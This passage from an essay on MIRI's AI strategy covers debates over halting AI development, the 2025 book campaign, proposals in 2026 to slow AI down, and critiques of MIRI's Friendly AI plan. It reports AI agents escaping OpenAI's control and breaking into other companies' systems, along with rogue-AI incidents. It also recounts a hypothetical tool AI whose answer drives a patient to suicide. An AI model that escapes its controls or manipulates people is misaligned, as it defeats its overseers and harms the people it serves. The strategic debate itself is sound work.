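The report by Scher and colleagues lists several drawbacks of a halt. The world would lose useful AI, and the United States would lose its technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets, financial markets would suffer, and some governments could abuse the new controls, though the report rates the danger of abuse lower than on the present course.

The biggest drawback of a halt would be losing the benefits a friendly superintelligence might bring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, that people can have the benefits later if they take the time to do the work properly, and that rushing would destroy them.

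This is a good answer for future generations, but a weaker one for people who will die during the halt. One reader of the 2024 strategy was much more reluctant than MIRI to shut everything down, because they put the risk of extinction this century below 20% and expected AI to be very good for people alive today.

About 60 million people die each year, which comes to 1.8 billion in a halt of thirty years. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would either kill all 8.2 billion people, with probability *p*, or prevent every one of those deaths. Suppose also that waiting would make it completely safe. The first assumption is very generous to those who want to go ahead, and the second is generous to MIRI. Counting only deaths over those thirty years, going ahead is better if

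*p* × 8.2 billion < 1.8 billion,

which means that *p* must be below about 22%. On these assumptions, the reader is right to oppose a long halt and MIRI's leaders, who think the risk is far higher, are right to demand one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. To defend that figure, they need to count the people who would never be born, or doubt that a superintelligence would save so many lives so soon. Both are reasonable, but they are further premises.

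### The book as a campaign

MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to raise an alarm, and producing and promoting it cost far more than MIRI earned from it. According to MIRI (2025), interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares reached millions of viewers. Those who praised the book included the economist Ben Bernanke, several former directors at the White House National Security Council, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read and others dismissed it. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with any confidence.

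The campaign also reached officials. In November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher was among the experts who spoke to a UN scientific advisory board about checking compliance with AI agreements. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026.

MIRI expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, or about 15 months of spending at the $8 million a year it planned for 2026. It wanted two years' worth, which explains the $6 million target of its December fundraiser. Most of what donors gave arrived in the last week of the year. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, little more than half the target, but the two large gifts of early 2026 more than made up the difference. Altogether MIRI had about

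$10 million + $3.4 million + $12.9 million = $26.3 million,

enough for more than three years at the planned rate.

On the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, its authors and Duncan Sabien published *One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year. It first reports that Anthropic had developed a model that could hack as well as a national government, and that AI agents had escaped from OpenAI's control and broken into other companies' systems. These events support the book's claim that developers can't reliably control what they build, but they also mean that AI development has already gone further than MIRI wanted.

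### Proposals to slow down in 2026

Others were now asking for something closer to what MIRI wanted. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 report predicted dire outcomes from AI, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. MIRI's halt has no end date because it depends on solving alignment, and nobody knows when that will happen.

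In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the sceptics at MIRI's 2013 strategy meeting, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, common safety standards in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) was suspicious of how quickly nearly everyone, including Amodei's rival Sam Altman at OpenAI, agreed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had also called for a possible slowdown.

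These demands are much weaker than MIRI's. Amodei would have companies keep making their models more capable, but more slowly, whereas MIRI's agreement would bar them from training another model even on the scale of 2025. Amodei also treats cooperation with authoritarian governments as desirable, while MIRI's plan fails without China.

The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) took a position much closer to MIRI's in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning.

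By November some of the argument had moved to whether a single company should stop. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which one leading company would stop its large training runs, move staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against concentrating on unilateral pauses. Alexander still supported a global pause, according to Zvi (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A conditional pause needs no treaty, so a company could begin one immediately. But by MIRI's estimate of how quickly competitors catch up, the pause would not gain much time unless others joined.

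How much credit MIRI deserves for this change is unclear. It had argued for a halt for more than two years, and members of Congress said its book had influenced them. But in a post that autumn, MIRI wrote that a "global conversation on AI" began after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the calls from company leaders and employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AIs. Any of these could have influenced people who had never read the book.

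No government has adopted MIRI's agreement. When Scher and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still acknowledged in the abstract that the political will for it did not exist.

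## Was the plan a mistake from the start?

MIRI's leaders gave up their plan because alignment research was too hard and too slow. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who invented updateless decision theory, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy, and that people had good enough reasons to see this at the time. He and a few others had been objecting for years. He therefore rejects a possible defence of the plan, that nobody knew in advance how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it turned out to be easy.

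### Early objections

Dai first objected in 2004, the year Yudkowsky published Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He suggested the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to make people more intelligent. He probably made this suggestion in "SIAI's direction", a message he sent to a mailing list on 23 October, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

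*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011) gave a reason to expect the plan to fail. Building any superintelligence must take some minimum level of intelligence, and humans seem to barely reach it. Building a friendly one is harder, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level were enough. Dai also thought that the risk of accidentally building a dangerous AI first rises and then falls as the builders get smarter. A weak team can't build a superintelligence at all, and a brilliant enough team would presumably avoid the mistakes, so he worried about the teams in between.

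A reader objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species invented windmills and, much later, space shuttles. The objection is a good one if there is plenty of time, but the institute believed it was in a race.

Another participant in the discussion listed ways in which even a failed attempt could do harm:

- Many people are competitive, so the attempt would give them an extra motive to build AGI themselves.
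- Unless the team had nearly perfect secrecy, its ideas and code would leak to builders who cared less about safety.
- The team might build an unfriendly AI by accident.
- It is hard to campaign against AI while trying to build one.

Somebody also proposed that researchers work only on questions whose answers would not help a careless AGI developer. The nature of morality seemed safe to study, but logical uncertainty did not, and it later became the subject of MIRI's best-known result, logical induction.

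### Karnofsky's critique

In 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He asked readers to imagine that it had designed a superintelligence and believed it had an airtight argument that the machine's goals were friendly. In this scenario, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90% if the institute then switched the machine on.

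Karnofsky quoted Dai's fear that a proof of friendliness could fail in the same ways as security proofs in cryptography, and thought even this understated the danger. The programmers might write down their values correctly and discover that those values lead somewhere terrible. Or the AI might have good goals but a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might stay hidden until the AI had already changed a great deal. He thought the plan amounted to "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

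Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for his figure. But Yudkowsky came to agree with much of the objection, writing in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could get a Sovereign right on the first attempt.

Karnofsky proposed an alternative he called "tool AI". An agent works out which action would best achieve a goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only shows its user the results. Google Maps, his example, isn't trying to get the driver anywhere, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought that programmers could build an AGI the same way by leaving out the instruction to act. Such a tool might help people with the Friendly AI problem so much that all earlier theory became unnecessary. He argued that the institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build agents instead.

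*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argues that a phrase like "just show people the plan" hides most of the difficulty. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and on harder problems, finding a good way to shorten the search takes invention. Researchers took about thirty years to write a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most twenty moves. A tool that did better than humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

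The tool would also need some standard for choosing what to tell people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a tool programmed to make accurate predictions for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the tool on results instead would reward it for saying false things that lead people to do what it counts as good. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need much the same team of specialists as a Friendly AI.

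He also pointed out that a lot of software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a trading program buys and sells within microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a person would outweigh the benefit. Karnofsky replied to the related argument that people would build agents to win a race. He said that anyone reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

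Both men were partly right. Language models became very good at answering questions before anyone could trust them with long tasks, which fits Karnofsky's view better than MIRI's. Companies then turned them into agents anyway. Karnofsky's point about reckless builders is now close to MIRI's position, since the halt MIRI proposes is a security measure rather than a theory.

Karnofsky's remaining objection to the theory was that it would probably become irrelevant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, and thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. He was largely right about the mathematics, which has little to do with how companies train AI today, but wrong about the distinction, since whether an AI has the goals its makers intended is now a central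 question for every leading developer.

He also doubted that this was the right organisation for the job. It had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test itself on something easier, such as a commercially useful invention. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. These points matter for a plan under which everyone's survival would depend on one small group's judgement, though they don't refute the case for Friendly AI.

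### Philosophy on a deadline

Carl Shulman, who had co-written the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, gave one of the better defences of the small team, quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Dai, 2013). He expected a well-run team to "adopt very high standards of proof" and to know its own limits. A main purpose of such a team was to be able to abandon, or in Yudkowsky's phrase "halt, melt, and catch fire", if it couldn't show that a design was safe.

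Dai asked how any team could meet such standards in philosophy. The design of a Friendly AI would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of them only implicit, and once the AI was in charge they might be fixed forever. Yet philosophers had fully settled almost none of their important problems. Suppose that a design depends on ten assumptions and that the team is right to be 90% sure of each. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

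0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Some of the errors might be harmless, so the danger may be smaller than this suggests, but being fairly sure of each assumption is not enough.

Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems are hard in a different way from predicting a protein's shape. He expected the answers to fit on a page once somebody had cleared up the confusion. He also didn't think that other philosophers' failures were much evidence about his own chances, because those who couldn't agree about free will seemed to him to think in a completely different way. Dai answered that the length of an answer has little to do with how hard it is to find. For example, the famous computer science question of whether P equals NP has a one-word answer. He was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the philosophical problems wrongly and think he had solved them correctly, not that he would fail to solve them and waste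 his donors' money.

Another reader said philosophy's record looks bad only because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Dai thought this had happened mostly with problems where people could check a proposed answer by proof or experiment. Answers to the problems in designing a Friendly AI didn't seem to be checkable in either way.

Paul Christiano's stronger reply was that a good outcome might not require solving these problems in advance. People could build AIs that left them in control and go on thinking afterwards. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, and Christiano saw no reason to believe that all of them required solving open problems in philosophy. Dai feared that while careful people worked out how to stay in control, others with simpler values or shorter horizons would release uncontrolled AIs and overtake them.

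Christiano's reply works much better as a defense of building a limited AI than of building a Sovereign, which would act on its makers' philosophy from the day they switched it on. Dai later said he would put somewhat less weight on this objection if he were arguing against a Task AGI, though even a Task AGI would depend on some philosophy, such as decision theory.

### Five arguments

By December 2025 Dai had five arguments against the plan that don't depend on alignment being technically hard:

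1. MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. The phrase recalls a warning to programmers against inventing their own encryption, because inventors rarely see the holes in their own work.
2. There might be safety problems that are hard to notice or to explain to others. A small team had little chance of finding them all in time.
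3. Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with this if people had known about it. MIRI would therefore have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others to join the race, and made it very difficult for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money.

The arguments about power and consent would hold even if the machine worked perfectly. Dai compares the consent argument with the 2025 statement that called for scientific consensus and public support before anyone builds superintelligence. A small team working quickly and in secret could not have met either condition.

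The argument about metaethics led to a dispute over how much weight to give professional philosophers. Dai thinks it is a bad idea to build a moral theory into an AI while most of them reject it. One reader asked what he would say to someone who had concluded that academic philosophy is too broken to deserve this respect. The same reader then gave much of the answer, that you aren't necessarily right even if everyone else is wrong. A team that distrusts philosophers has a reason to ignore their verdict, but this doesn't show that its own theory is safe to use.

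### Would anyone have pressed the button?

Dai's argument about hidden problems leads to a dilemma even if alignment is easy and the team has built a safe machine. The team still has to decide whether to switch it on, and a small team in a hurry can't be confident that it has found every hidden problem. If it is cautious, it will realise this and never launch, and the plan will have been pointless. If it launches anyway, it is reckless, even if everything happens to go well.

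A reader who had come to the field through Yudkowsky's essays replied that one can try to solve the problem without being overconfident, and not build the AI if the attempt fails. This reader would probably want MIRI to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it several times and had a fair way to govern its use. Dai doubted that a small, secretive team could do such checking, because even in cryptography, where a whole profession has good reasons to attack published proofs, some mistakes survive for years. The reader thought this argument proved too much, since experts do build systems that are probably quite secure.

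That is true, but a bank can replace an encryption system that turns out to be weak, while a team that launches a superintelligence may have no chance to replace it. The team therefore needs a much higher standard than "probably quite secure."

Dai's dilemma is still too strict, because whether a launch is reckless depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the team thinks its machine has a 60% chance of turning out well. If it can safely wait, launching is indefensible. But if a careless rival is about to launch a machine with only a 10% chance of turning out well, and nobody can stop it, launching the team's machine is the better gamble. So a cautious team might launch in an emergency, and the plan would not be pointless. However, the team would have to estimate both numbers itself, and its rivals could make the same argument with more optimistic estimates of their own machines, so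 the first to launch might be the most overconfident.

Oliver Habryka thinks a prediction Shulman made in 2011, apparently in the passage Dai quotes, has come true. MIRI did its secret research, saw that it was not going to work, and stopped. This counts in the institute's favour, since many organisations would have carried on.

But stopping in 2020 was a much easier test than the one Dai describes. The researchers had few results and nothing to launch, so they never had to give up a finished machine that seemed to work while rivals were close behind. Dai thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world. Stopping also can't undo any harm the attempt has already done, such as leaking ideas or motivating new rivals.

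### Compared with what?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued against Dai in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describing his comment as about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. He had always understood the case for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, Dai would have to show that another plan was better, because listing this one's faults would not refute the case for it.

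Byrnes thinks somebody will eventually build superintelligence, because he expects it to depend more on ideas than on huge amounts of computing power. He imagines a large international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would be more democratic but would still have to rely on disputed philosophy. It would probably ignore hidden safety problems, some of its staff could seize enormous power, and most of the world might not want it to go ahead. If it waited for everyone to agree, someone else would build the AI first. Byrnes expects it to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse.

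This is a good reply to anyone who wants a different organisation to build superintelligence, though it exaggerates the similarity. An open project could at least invite thousands of outsiders to look for mistakes, and governments could remove its directors. More importantly, the reply doesn't work against people who want nobody to build superintelligence for now, because a halt, despite its own dangers, doesn't require anyone to trust a small team's metaethics.

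The dispute therefore depends on whether a halt, or at least a long delay, was possible. The institute had thought since 2001 that it was not. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* makes fun of this attitude with an imaginary conversation. Some people set out to save the world by designing a perfectly good, godlike AI, and give up after a decade and a half because it is too hard. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that they may be arrogant, but they aren't delusional enough to think they could coordinate that many people.

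The joke is fair about the order in which people considered the options, but it relies partly on hindsight. When the institute made its plan, few people outside its circle worried about superintelligence. The institute also could not have known that frontier AI would need thousands of specialised chips, which now make a ban look enforceable. Yudkowsky had reasons to think in 2004 that a treaty was hopeless. But the institute could have spent more of the following years finding out whether a treaty was still hopeless, and building support for one in case it wasn't.

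The reader who defended trying had also signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and Dai asked how the two positions fitted together. The reader answered that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. This is close to the institute's original argument, and it depends on correctly judging that someone else is about to succeed.

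### Did the institute help start the race?

DeepMind is the clearest case. According to an article Dai cites, Shane Legg learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky provided an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but could not find them. In his 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky mentioned that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, already had several million dollars of venture capital.

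Thiel also supported the institute, but may not have shared its fears. Karnofsky watched him speak at the institute's conferences and got the impression that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which was hard to reconcile with the view that AGI would be catastrophic by default. So the institute seems to have helped an AGI company find money from someone who was not especially worried about AGI. Dai says that the plan inspired OpenAI as well, but gives no comparable history.

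Byrnes objects that all this is evidence about the effects of telling people how important and dangerous superintelligence would be, rather than the effects of trying to build Friendly AI. The institute was doing both, but it could have done either without the other, and the talk and the introduction did not depend on the plan to build. Byrnes would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI to superintelligence, and guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail to build anything powerful. Legg's comment in 2008 that a team which insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race also suggests that DeepMind was not founded out of fear of MIRI, since people don't usually start a company because they are afraid of a rival they expect to lose.

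Byrnes thinks that the publicity probably brought AGI closer but also helped to create the field of alignment, and he has mixed feelings about whether it was a mistake. By default he favours telling people when their lives are at risk. Dai can't easily object to the publicity, since he had asked for more of it in 2004. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, told Karnofsky by telephone that its most important contribution by far was to have pointed out the problem, since many AI developers he had talked to were not aware of it (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

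Byrnes's distinction is a weaker reply to the rest of Dai's fifth argument. As the reader in 2011 had predicted, an organisation trying to build superintelligence will find it awkward to demand that everyone else stop. The plan also made it respectable, among people who worried about AI, to use the excuse that a dangerous AI is coming and so careful people should build one first. Any company can claim to be the careful one. Dai's essay gives no direct evidence that DeepMind or OpenAI took the excuse from MIRI, so this harm is plausible but unproven.

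### Enhancement first

Dai's own alternative was to make people more intelligent and leave Friendly AI to them. The writer Vernor Vinge had already discussed enhancing human intelligence in 1993, as one possible route to superhuman intelligence. Dai, who read Vinge at college, had expected whole academic disciplines to grow up around the question of which route to take.

*Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with an IQ of 180 or above, while others tried to delay all significant AI projects until these people had grown up. It also mentioned drugs, brain surgery and uploading. It argued that human values would be more likely to have some influence on the future if any of this went wrong than if an AI project did.

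In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence first and decided against it, though without much confidence. He compared building AI to building a jumbo jet, and enhancing humans to inflating a bird until it could carry passengers. He argued that waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal if AI is easier to build, and that working on Friendly AI in the meantime does no harm if AI is much harder. He therefore thought that deliberately not working on Friendly AI would help only in a small range of cases. He added that he might "switch jobs" if somebody found an easier and safer way to enhance people that was powerful enough to matter.

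Dai replied that Yudkowsky had left out a likely case, in which Unfriendly AI might be about as hard as enhancement, and Friendly AI much harder than either. An attempt to build Friendly AI would then fail, take people and money away from enhancement, and help Unfriendly AI arrive first.

Byrnes doubts that more geniuses would help, because today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI. If alignment would take 60 years at the present pace and dangerous AI 30, a new generation of geniuses who doubled the speed of all research would cut those times to 30 and 15. Dangerous AI would still come first, and it would come 15 years sooner. With these numbers, enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AI.

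Dai had given a reason in 2011 to expect some difference of this kind. Smarter people should see the danger more clearly and find the extra work of making an AI safe less daunting, so they would be less tempted to skip it. Byrnes replies that, from what he has seen, intelligence and good judgement about AI seem largely unrelated. Selecting embryos for personality as well might help, but nobody knows how to do that yet, and parents would have no special reason to choose children who would worry about AI.

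Byrnes's objection is strong against enhancement by itself but much weaker against MIRI's current proposal, because a halt would make it harder for the new geniuses to speed up dangerous AI.

Timing is also a problem. If a programme begun in 2011 had produced its first children in 2016, they would turn 16 in 2032, the year by which the typical MIRI researcher polled in 2023 expected AGI. Even an early start would probably not have been enough without the delay that Dai also wanted.

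Few people pursued enhancement, although Justin Shovelain circulated a document arguing for it in 2011 and most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI discouraged further work, but he has no direct evidence. A participant in the 2025 discussion remembered a different obstacle. When this person said that enhancement needed money and talent, others sometimes asked whether MIRI wasn't already working on it.
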